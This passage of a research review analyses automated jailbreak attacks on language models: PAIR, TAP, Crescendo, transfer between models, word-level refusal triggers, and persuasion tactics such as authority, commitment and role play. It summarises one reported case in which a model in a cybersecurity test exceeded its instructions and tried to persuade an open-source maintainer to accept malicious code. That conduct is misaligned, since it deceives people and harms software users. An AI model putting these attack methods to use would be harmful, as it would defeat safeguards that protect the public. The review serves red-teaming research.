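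*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how wording affects refusal, using eight open-weight models. Adding one alarming but unrelated word to the end of prompts that all eight had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate chat, one of the models could usually identify the word that didn't belong, yet adding the word still made it refuse more often. In harmless requests that the models had refused, replacing one word to which they were sensitive with a synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word to which they weren't sensitive changed the rate by at most 2 points.

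Refusals of harmful requests also fell, by 8 to 23 points, when one word was replaced with a harmless-sounding synonym. About a quarter of the harmful requests had no such synonym. Most of the requests refused before the change were still refused after it, so these models were responding to more than vocabulary. The experiments didn't test whether safety training had caused the sensitivity to wording, and they included no closed models.

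Refusals can follow a regular pattern that is still hard for people to guess. Zhang and colleagues tried 24 words, of six kinds, that they expected to reassure a model. None of the six kinds lowered refusal, and one raised it. They didn't test whether a language model would guess better.

### What an attacker may know in advance

An attacking model may be able to predict what another model will refuse because developers train their models on overlapping text and use similar methods to teach refusal. That text includes years of public discussion about jailbreaks, so the attacker has probably learned from descriptions of what other models refuse and which jailbreaks have worked on them.

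An early experiment hints that a language model can predict what other models will refuse. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive phrases in harmful requests, then used an automatic procedure to disguise them. The attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude v1.3, whose refusals GPT-4 had not been shown. However, the researchers didn't test the same disguise on randomly chosen phrases, so it may explain more of the attack's success than GPT-4's choice of phrases does.

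PAIR's transfer results are a better test. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to other models, then did the same with the prompts that had worked on Vicuna. These are the success rates, in per cent, beside those for attacking each model directly:

| Target | Prompts found on GPT-4 | Prompts found on Vicuna | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71 | – | 88 |
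| GPT-3.5 | 65 | 52 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro | 44 | 25 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | – | 27 | 48 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns have different denominators. The direct attacks covered 100 requests, with up to 90 messages for each. The transfer columns include only prompts that had already succeeded on the original model, 48 for GPT-4 and 88 for Vicuna. The 2% for Claude Instant is therefore a single prompt. Selecting successful prompts also selects easier requests, which may be why GPT-3.5 resisted transferred prompts less often than direct attacks.

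Chao and colleagues suggest that prompts in ordinary language exploit vulnerabilities that models share because their training data are similar. The results partly support this. Gemini was easier to attack directly than GPT-3.5, but prompts from both source models transferred to it less often, so transfer depends on more than how weak the target is. The models' origins may explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company, and Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

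Shared training text can't be the whole explanation, though. The version of Vicuna in this test was based on Llama 2, so it had learned from the same original text as Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Yet only one of the 88 prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on Meta's version. The two models differed in their later training, including Meta's extensive safety training.

The Claude results are harder to interpret. Claude's refusal pattern may have differed from GPT-4's, or Claude may have refused more requests of every kind, since direct attacks also failed almost every time. PAIR's reliance on role play may also have contributed to the failures. Its role-play prompts alone could produce 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna, but an earlier Claude model had already learned to refuse role play almost automatically.

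### Common weaknesses or knowledge of a target

A prompt that works on several models may just be a good prompt. In that case, transfer reveals weaknesses common to most models, and the attacker needn't know anything about its particular target. PAIR's figures can't rule this out, because Chao and colleagues didn't report how the prompts that failed on GPT-4 performed on other models. If those prompts also worked on Vicuna most of the time, then knowing that a prompt succeeded on GPT-4 does little to help predict whether it will work on Vicuna.

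In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) included failed jailbreaks as well as successful ones. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent all 10,329 resulting prompts to 20 open-weight models, collecting ten replies to each. For every pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on one predicted its success on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represented text by checking whether both placed the same prompts near each other internally, using a set of 10,000 harmless prompts.

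Prediction was never poor between very similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, as expected if certain prompts work on nearly every model. But common weaknesses alone don't explain why similarity should matter, because such prompts should transfer to similar and dissimilar models alike. Angell and colleagues also found that training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between them. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer, and it helps explain why open-weight models can stand in for closed ones. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. This goes further than the 2023 account, although similar models may well have similar gaps in their safety training too.

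Measurements of individual words also suggest that models share some sensitivities and differ in others. For each of eight models, Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly they pushed the model towards refusal. The rankings for seven models correlated with the ranking for the eighth at between 0.36 and 0.76, where 1 would mean identical order. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. For five of the seven, the model's own ranking predicted refusals better than the eighth model's ranking did. The researchers had chosen 16 of the 40 words in that test because two rankings placed them differently, which made the test more likely to show differences between models.

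The objection is therefore largely right about what transfer proves, but common weaknesses may be enough for an attacker to choose a promising first message. These weaknesses become less useful once a developer has trained against them, and well-known ones are the easiest to train against. That would fit the Italian researchers' results on Anthropic's 2026 models, where adaptive attacks did better than fixed disguises.

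To show knowledge of a particular target, an attacker would have to predict, before sending anything, which wordings that target will refuse. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate than a forecast based on the average behaviour of other models. None of these studies ran that test.

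## Learning from a refusal or trying many times

An attacker that can't predict a target's refusals can still react to them. Each new message is also another attempt, so the attacker's success rate can rise even if its messages don't improve. A rising rate alone therefore doesn't show what researchers often describe as learning, where the attacker reads a refusal and writes a better message.

### Three meanings of learning

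An attacker can adapt within a conversation without any change to its weights, because it reads its earlier messages, the target's replies and the judge's scores before it writes again. Most systems discard this record before moving on to the next request.

An attacker can also use information it had before the first message, including everything its training text contained about jailbreaks and any examples or advice that researchers put in its instructions. None of this information comes from the target's refusals.

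Finally, researchers can change the attacker's weights, so that it becomes more likely to write messages like the ones that worked.

Unlike all three, search doesn't require the attacker to use its failures. The attacker produces many messages, which must be varied, and a judge picks out any that succeed.

### The PAIR loop

In PAIR, the 2023 method from Chao and colleagues, the attacker proposes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a revised prompt. With each new prompt it also writes a short assessment of how to improve on the previous ones. This repeats until an attempt succeeds or the attacker reaches its limit on attempts.

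Chao and colleagues say that PAIR relies critically on this back-and-forth. The attacker has a record of the exchange, but the target receives each prompt on its own, so PAIR can't gradually make the target more likely to comply. A refusal can help the attacker only by improving the wording of a later prompt.

PAIR's successful attacks took an average of 10 messages on Vicuna and about 24 on GPT-4, whereas a leading search over tokens (word fragments) used about 256,000 queries for each request on Vicuna. A language model evidently writes much better candidates than such a search does, but this comparison doesn't show whether the refusals helped it write them.

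When Chao and colleagues varied the length of PAIR's conversations, they found that jailbreaks were most likely to come on the first or second message. Further messages helped less and less, and in conversations of more than 50 messages the results got worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They therefore chose many short conversations over a few long ones. When the first message in a conversation succeeds, the attacker hasn't yet seen a refusal in that conversation, so refusals can't have helped it.

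The diminishing returns are weaker evidence against learning than they seem. Suppose that for half of all requests any message has a 40% chance of working, and for the other half no message ever works. Then 20% of all conversations succeed on the first message, 12% on the second and about 7% on the third. The attacker hasn't changed, but the easier requests succeed early, so more of the remaining ones are impossible. Now suppose the attacker learns from the first refusal, and its second message has a 50% chance on the easier requests. The second message still succeeds in only 15% of all conversations, fewer than the first. PAIR's attacker could therefore be learning even though its later messages succeed less often.

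Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. In this test Mixtral, an open-weight model, attacked Vicuna:

| Version of PAIR | Success rate (%) | Average messages per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 93 | 13.0 |
| Without the self-assessment | 87 | 14.7 |
| Without examples of jailbreak prompts | 76 | 14.0 |

The examples contain knowledge that people supplied in advance, and removing them lowered the score almost three times as much as removing the self-assessment did. Without the examples, the attacker's prompts seemed more direct and less creative. Removing the self-assessment lowered the score by six points, which may not mean much, since the same two models scored 88% in the paper's main experiment. Even if the drop is real, it doesn't measure how much the refusals helped, because the attacker could still read every reply in every version of the test.

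Success also depended on which model was the attacker. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a weaker attacker, and that it had more trouble producing prompts in the required format. The differences may come mostly from abilities each model had before the attack began, though some models may also use the target's replies better than others.

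Some evidence suggests that attack prompts need revising. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), researchers gave a small open-weight model 45 sets of instructions and had it write attack prompts from each. The prompts failed as first written, so the researchers used PAIR to refine them. But refinement also gives the attacker more attempts, so this doesn't show whether the prompts needed better wording or just more tries.

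### TAP: more candidates, fewer survivors

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards any that have strayed from the original request, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and only the highest-scoring prompts go forward to the next round.

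Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, using Vicuna as the attacker in both:

| Target | TAP success (%) | PAIR success (%) | TAP average messages | PAIR average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 60 | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 | 44 | 22.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 78 | 16.2 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 24 | 116.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |

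TAP did better against all five targets and used fewer messages against the three OpenAI models. GPT-4 both guided the attacks and judged the results, which could have inflated the rates. But the researchers also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and got similar results.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed TAP's two additions one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without the step that discards off-topic prompts, success fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of messages rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They explain that off-topic prompts can score well and crowd out prompts that still ask for the right thing. The step uses no information about the target and corrects the attacker's tendency to drift away from its request.

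When the attacker wrote only one revision at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated this version 40 times and counted a success if any repetition worked. Branching therefore does more than add attempts. When there are several candidates, the target's replies determine which ones the attack keeps, so information from the target guides the attack through selection. This selection could work even if the attacker ignored the text of every refusal.

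TAP has kept its advantage over PAIR on newer models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with Mixtral as the attacker and counted only the first ten messages to the target. PAIR succeeded on 39% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini and TAP on 67%. The rates were 22% and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 2% and 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference on Claude is doubtful because a second evaluator, which graded replies from 0 to 1, gave the two methods almost the same average, 0.22 for PAIR and 0.21 for TAP.

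### The same budget without feedback

The most direct way to separate adaptation from search is to compare an attacker that reads the target's replies with the same attacker writing blind:

gain from feedback = *S*<sub>feedback</sub>(*N*) − *S*<sub>blind</sub>(*N*),

where *S* is the success rate after *N* prompts. Both versions get the same number of chances, so any difference must come from the feedback.

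Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, come close to this comparison. They used a small attacker, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and allowed it 120 prompts for each request. PAIR and TAP fed the target's replies back to it. In a third condition it wrote 120 independent prompts and saw no replies. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over three versions of the attacker's set-up:

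| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 47.2 |

Independent prompts did better in all 12 combinations of target and set-up. On Llama 3, the calculated effect of feedback with PAIR is a loss of about 50 points, which would mean that reading refusals makes the attack less effective.

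That is hard to accept without question, because an attacker that ignored the replies should do about as well as one that never saw them. For PAIR to fall so far behind, its prompts must have become worse or too similar, or it must have stopped early on replies that the final judge didn't accept. A small model may be especially prone to repeating its own failed prompts. PAIR's success rate also depends heavily on how researchers run it. On GPT-4.1 mini, Tan and colleagues got a 39% success rate from PAIR in ten messages, while Hu and colleagues got between 11% and 17% in 120 messages. The two teams used different attackers and different requests. Hu and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, and researchers may put less effort into optimizing the methods they hope to beat. Their result is good evidence that independent prompts are effective, but weak evidence that feedback is generally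 harmful.

Their own method provides better evidence that a target's replies contain useful information. It updates the attacker's weights during the attack, using scores for the replies. This raised the success rate by 9 to 23 percentage points over independent prompts from the same starting attacker. Both methods had 120 prompts per request, so the improvement can't come from extra attempts. The updated attacker also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which the unchanged attacker had failed, depending on the target and set-up. However, a small model may be unable to use the information in the replies just by reading them.

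### Parts of a longer conversation

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation with the target for each attempt. Crescendo and the other attacks in MT-JailBench continue the same conversation, so the target's earlier replies become part of its next input. This lets an attacker build on a partial answer in a way that PAIR can't.

Zhang and colleagues divided each of their five conversational attacks into five parts: a judge that evaluates replies, a part that sets the overall strategy, a generator that writes the messages, a refiner that repairs a message after it fails, and a controller that decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced the generator, then the refiner, then the controller, with the corresponding parts of other attacks, while keeping the budget and the judge the same.

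Changing the generator made the biggest difference, and every replacement for Crescendo's own generator lowered success substantially. Changing the refiner or the controller had moderate effects. The generators of Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger two may do well because they make better use of the target's replies. The generator's contribution therefore includes some adaptation, while "refinement" covers only the repair of a message that has just failed, so the results do not show that writing good messages matters more than reacting to replies. The test may also favour Crescendo's generator, because the experiment began with Crescendo's other parts in place.

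The same benchmark shows how much some attacks depend on search. ActorBreaker can switch to a new approach, X-Teaming can restart with a different strategy, and Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly. When these three were limited to ten exchanges and no restarts, their success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target. Under the same limits, Crescendo's rate changed by at most five points in either direction.

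Attempts can also vary without a plan. X-Teaming lists distinct strategies and uses a new one in each run. Crescendo has a single strategy, and its runs differ because the attacking model's wording is partly random. Zhang and colleagues ran both generators repeatedly with the same refiner and controller. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming improved more gradually, but they ended at about the same level. An attacker that appears to try a new idea after each failure may therefore do no better than one that repeats the same general approach in different words.

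### Better judges and better prompts

If attackers learn from feedback, more accurate feedback should help them write better prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running PAIR with two small attackers, versions of Vicuna and Llama 3, and changing the judge that scored replies during the attack. More capable judges agreed more closely with an independent classifier, so their feedback was more accurate.

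When the researchers used only the prompt that the judge had ranked highest, a better judge produced a higher success rate. When they counted a success if any of 25 prompts had worked, changing the judge made almost no difference, so a better judge helped select prompts but did not improve them.

This suggests that PAIR's attackers make little use of the scores. They may still learn from the refusals, because they could read the target's replies whichever judge was scoring them. Both attackers were also small, and a more capable one might make better use of an accurate score.

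*MEEA* (2025) describes a different attack that did benefit from richer feedback. The attack repeatedly alters a chain of prompts, guided by a judge's score and by measures of toxicity and similarity in meaning. With only the judge's score, average success fell from about 95% to 77% on both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. Without the search, it was still 75% on Llama 3.1 and 72% on GPT-4. The first set of prompts therefore accounted for about three quarters of the success, and the search added the rest. This doesn't show that the attacker learned from reading refusals, since a search can use a score without interpreting the target's reply.

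A system can also learn which instructions to give its attacker. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine harmful requests and tactics collected from many people into instructions for an attacking model. A separate component learns from past results which combinations to try next. This approach was substantially more effective than combining them at random, and it produced more varied attacks. Because the learning happens in the separate component, the attacker needn't interpret any refusals.

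A human red teamer who finds a trick on one request will try it on the next. Panfilov and colleagues see the failure to do this as a limitation of the attacks they tested. AutoDAN-Turbo is designed to discover strategies and reuse them, but its results so far are modest. In the ten-message test by Tan and colleagues, it did slightly better than PAIR against two of the three closed models and equally well against the third. TAP beat it on all three by at least 11 points.

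### Do refusals guide the attacker?

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that accurate refusals actively help an attacker. They tested PAIR against an input filter, a separate model that reads each prompt and returns a refusal if the user's intent seems malicious. In their view, each correct refusal tells the attacker that its latest disguise has failed, so it can try a better one. They sampled 100 attacks and recorded how many had succeeded by each step:

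| Step | Successful so far (%) | New successes at this step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 | 36 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 |

According to its caption, the table covers only successful PAIR attacks, so the total was bound to reach 100%. It therefore doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker eventually bypasses the filter completely. The 12% at the first step is also a share of the attacks that eventually worked, so it doesn't show that the filter blocked 88% of malicious prompts in general.

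The overall success rate was much lower in the paper's larger test, where almost every attack failed regardless of how many refusals the attacker read. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, PAIR succeeded on 2.2% of 3,817 requests without the filter and 0.9% with it.

The timing of the successes still suggests that the attacker's later prompts differed from its earlier ones in some way that affected whether they worked. If every prompt had the same chance of working, or if some requests were just easier than others, new successes would be most common at the first step and then decline, as in the worked example for PAIR. Here 44% of successes came at the fourth step. Among attacks that hadn't yet succeeded, the share that did so rose from 14% at the third step to 69% at the fourth. Selecting only successful attacks inflates these shares, but it can't turn a steady decline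 into a late peak.

The refusals may have caused that change, but there are other explanations. The attacker also had access to its earlier prompts, and might have disguised the request more heavily each time regardless of what the filter returned. It might also have drifted away from the request until there was no malicious intent left for the filter to detect. PAIR's judge should have rejected off-topic answers, but judges make mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues relied on the attack's own reports of success. The experiment had no comparison group in which the attacker made the same number of attempts without access to the refusals.

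Zhao and colleagues propose a defense that sends the attacker a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. The defense's success also wouldn't show whether the attacker learns from refusals, because it can work just by making the attacker stop too soon.

### How much is adaptation?

A better experiment would run one attacker on the same requests in three ways, with the same number of messages each time. The attacker would receive the target's real replies in the first, no replies in the second, and refusals of unrelated requests in the third. If it succeeded no more often with real replies than with unrelated refusals, it would be gaining nothing from what the target wrote.

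Until someone runs that test, the most reasonable estimate is that PAIR and TAP succeed mostly through search and prior knowledge, at least with the small or older attackers in these experiments. Adapting to the text of refusals probably helps too, but nobody has measured how much. The six-point difference from PAIR's self-assessment is only a rough hint. TAP's branching made a much larger difference, 36 points, and part of that came from using the target's replies to select prompts. Attacks that continue a single conversation probably adapt more, since the two strongest attacks in MT-JailBench both write each message in response to the target's replies.

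These results make the number and variety of attempts a more immediate concern for developers than how much an attacker can learn from each refusal. That could change with stronger attackers, because the models that made little use of feedback in these tests were mostly small. A model that reasons well about a refusal might learn much more from it.

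## Whether attacking models persuade their targets

In security, social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into handing over information, money or access. In a typical case, a caller pretends to be a manager and asks the help desk for a new password. AI models can now do this to people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions a model that went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test and tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

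Much of what makes social engineering work on people is missing when the target is a language model. An employee may obey a false manager because a real one could dismiss them, or do a favour to keep a colleague friendly. A model has no job to lose and no reason to fear the user. It usually remembers nothing once a conversation ends, so a user can't build a relationship with it over weeks. But this lack of memory also helps the attacker, because a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't become wary after a suspicious attempt, as an employee would. The model also usually can't check a claim of authority, whereas an employee could ring the manager back.

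The view that attacking models persuade their targets depends on three claims: that models trained on human text respond to social cues much as people do, that attacking models write such cues into their messages, and that these cues cause the target to comply. The last claim is the hardest to test, because a message that contains a social cue always contains other content that might have caused the compliance.

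### Do social cues change a model's answers?

At the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, explain how a cue could work on something without feelings. In ordinary writing, an expert's title often comes shortly before somebody agrees to something, and so do compliments, favours and deadlines. A model that has learned to predict text may therefore have learned that

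P(comply | request and cue) > P(comply | request).

Training on human feedback could strengthen the effect, because people tend to reward polite and cooperative replies.

Researchers tested seven principles of persuasion set out by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. These are authority, commitment (getting agreement to something small first), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the claim that others already do it) and unity (a shared identity). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive message and a neutral one of similar length and tone, then ran each message with each request 1,000 times. Over the 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33% of the time with the neutral messages and 72% of the time with the persuasive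 ones.

In May 2026, a larger experiment by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before answering. The requests were for help making six regulated substances. Each combination of model, substance, principle and version had 500 conversations, for a total of 126,000. Compliance, including partial answers that left out key details, rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

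The table gives compliance rates in per cent. The 2025 columns cover only the lidocaine request.

| Principle | 2025, neutral | 2025, persuasive | 2026, neutral | 2026, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7 | 95.2 | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | 0.7 | 100.0 | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | 99.9 | 99.6 | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 85.4 | 92.3 | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | 47.9 | 77.0 | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | 1.0 | 17.5 | 57 | 76 |
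| Unity | 29.6 | 54.2 | 23 | 45 |

People wrote all these messages in advance, and no attacking model took part, so the experiments show only that social cues can change a model's answer. The effect is sometimes large. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a cue of unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% on a question about making a steroid.

GPT-4o mini answered the same chemistry question between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on which neutral message came with it. Wording that wasn't meant to persuade could therefore affect the answer rate as much as any of the seven persuasion principles.

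In the 2026 experiment, the neutral message for commitment was the question alone, and it got answers 47% of the time. Of the seven persuasive messages, only those for commitment, social proof and scarcity did better, and for social proof and scarcity the neutral messages did better too. The six persuasive messages other than commitment averaged 46%, no better than the question alone. They still showed an effect because they were compared with matching neutral messages, which averaged even less. That comparison is a fair way to isolate a cue, but it doesn't tell an attacker whether persuasion works better than just asking.

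A result from the insult test supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini insulted the user 19% of the time when asked plainly. In the neutral version of social proof, Meincke and colleagues told it that only 8% of other models had complied, which should have discouraged it if anything, but it complied 90% of the time. Changing the 8% to 92% raised compliance only to 96%. Both versions also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, which probably mattered much more than the claim about other models.

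For the 2026 experiment, the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point rise may not extend to requests that a model always refuses. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases. In the rest, compliance was already too close to zero or 100% for persuasion to show an effect.

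Persuasion had less than half as large an effect in the 2026 study as in the 2025 one. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to the 2025 study's use of insults, an easier request. But in that study, persuasion raised compliance with the lidocaine request by 38 points, almost exactly as much as with the insult. The smaller effect is more likely due to the 2026 study's newer models and its requests about substances more tightly controlled than lidocaine.

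### Do models respond as people do?

The 2025 effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social-science experiments on people, so GPT-4o mini was not responding to persuasion quite as a person would. In interview remarks quoted in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro give two better reasons to compare models with people. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. Newer models also complied far less when they noticed a persuasion tactic, much as people resist a salesman whose technique they recognise, so the researchers had to make their cues subtler. The quoted remarks include no figures, and a model that refuses after spotting a tactic may just be treating it as a sign of bad intent.

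Medical researchers have run a much larger test of authority. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models clinical cases in which somebody asked for something unsafe, such as skipping a patient's consent. The models chose among two unsafe and two safe actions, either with no added pressure or under one of six kinds based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Over some 10 million answers, an order from a superior had the largest effect of the six, yet it raised harmful choices only from 14.3% to 16.0%. Adding a short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe brought the rate under authority down to 9.6%, so the reminder mattered far more than the order. (The preprint's overall averages are slightly higher than any of its rates for single conditions, so the exact figures need some caution.)

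This effect is weaker than Wharton's, although the two experiments differ in almost everything, including the models. One likely reason is that Wharton chose requests that the models already granted some of the time. Another is that Omar and colleagues averaged over three wordings of each kind of pressure, whereas the Wharton results depend heavily on the wording of each principle. In a related finding, Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that AI agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests when they were given a lower status.

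Social cues do affect models, then, but by very different amounts, and a cue that works on one model may do nothing to another.

### Attackers that work from a list of tactics

Language models can write persuasively. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), covered only seven studies and found too little evidence to say whether models or people were more persuasive overall.

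AI's advantage in persuading people may not carry over to persuading other models. Hackenburg and colleagues traced that advantage to the speed and quantity of the information the AI supplied. When they limited it to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. A target model has usually learned from much the same text as its attacker, so it should learn less from a large number of facts than a person would.

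Models can also use a specific persuasion technique when instructed to. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences, grouped them into 13 strategies, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any technique they named. About 93% of the rewrites applied the technique correctly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) condensed the list to six broad categories, including appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency, and treated persuasion as one of several families of jailbreaks.

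Zeng and colleagues' results did much to popularise the idea that models can be persuaded out of refusing. The models they targeted are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. In their first test, GPT-3.5 refused all 42 harmful requests when asked plainly, but complied with some in every category after a model rewrote them persuasively. They then retrained the rewriting model on 230 successful prompts and tested it on 50 other requests. Each trial went through up to 40 persuasion techniques, each in a new conversation, until one worked. Within ten trials, or up to 400 messages per request, they succeeded on at least 92% of requests to each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Within three trials, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88% respectively, and 0% for two Claude models.

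Zeng and colleagues didn't compare this result with 400 rewrites that contained no persuasion, so it could come from the persuasion, from rewording in general or from the number of attempts. Persuasive rewriting can also change what the message asks for. One published example makes an emotional appeal and then requests only a general description of the chemistry of explosives. A target may answer partly because the message asks for less.

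A later experiment has a similar problem, but its figures allow a rough correction. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had a model without safety training rewrite 520 harmful requests using each of Cialdini's seven principles. They counted a success if any of the seven rewrites worked, and compared this with a single plain attempt. The formula for repeated attempts gives the most that seven plain attempts could have achieved, if each was independent. The figures are per cent:

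| Target | One plain attempt | Seven plain attempts, at most | Seven persuasive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 3 | 20 | 79 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 81 | 66 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 2 | 14 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 5 | 29 |

The extra attempts alone could account for the whole improvement on the first three models, but not on the other three. The rewriting must have helped there, though ordinary rewording might have helped too. The principles also ranked differently from model to model. Authority was the most effective on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama 3. If the models had learned a general habit of deferring to experts from the text they all share, their rankings should agree more than this, although people also differ in what persuades them.

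### Role play and meaningless strings

In PAIR, Chao and colleagues gave the attacking model one of three sets of instructions, built around role play, logical appeal or the endorsement of an authority. They normally ran all three side by side, but they also tested each alone against Vicuna. With role play, the attacker found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks, while authority was typically the least effective. But Zeng and colleagues had found authority among the most effective techniques on GPT-3.5, so a tactic's success evidently depends on the target and on who writes the prompts.

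Role play isn't one of Cialdini's principles, and Zeng and colleagues class it as a different kind of attack. A persuasive message gives the target a reason to agree, while role play asks it to write as a character who may not have to decide whether to agree. Social engineering inspired PAIR, but PAIR's best results came from role play, the framing that least resembles social engineering. PAIR's target also sees each message on its own, so a tactic like commitment, which builds on an earlier reply, couldn't work.

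An attack can work with no social content, so a target can fail without anyone persuading it. The gibberish strings that token-level searches produce contain no flattery or appeals to experts. Chao and colleagues took strings that had worked on Vicuna and sent them to GPT-3.5, where 57% worked again, compared with 52% of PAIR's prompts. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, strings and persuasion both had an 86% success rate on GPT-3.5.

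This objection shows that attacks can succeed without persuasion, but not that they never persuade. The strings also did badly on GPT-4. Only 4% of them transferred in Chao and colleagues' test, compared with 27% of PAIR's prompts, and none worked in Zeng and colleagues' test, where persuasion succeeded on 88% of requests. Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added defenses against strings by then, and ordinary language is harder to block, whether or not it works by persuasion.

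### An attacker that makes up its own arguments

In all of these experiments, people chose the tactics. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, left more of the choice to the attacker. It played a user who wanted an essay against a scientific or historical consensus, and had five messages in which to get it. Its instructions named the claim and told it to bring a new argument each time, but didn't supply the arguments. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen 3.5 and Grok 4.20 each attacked both of the others and a second copy of themselves, on six topics, with ten conversations for each combination. The table gives the share of conversations that produced an essay, in per cent:

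| Attacker | Opus as target | Qwen as target | Grok as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 65 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen | 58 | 28 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 5 | 0 |

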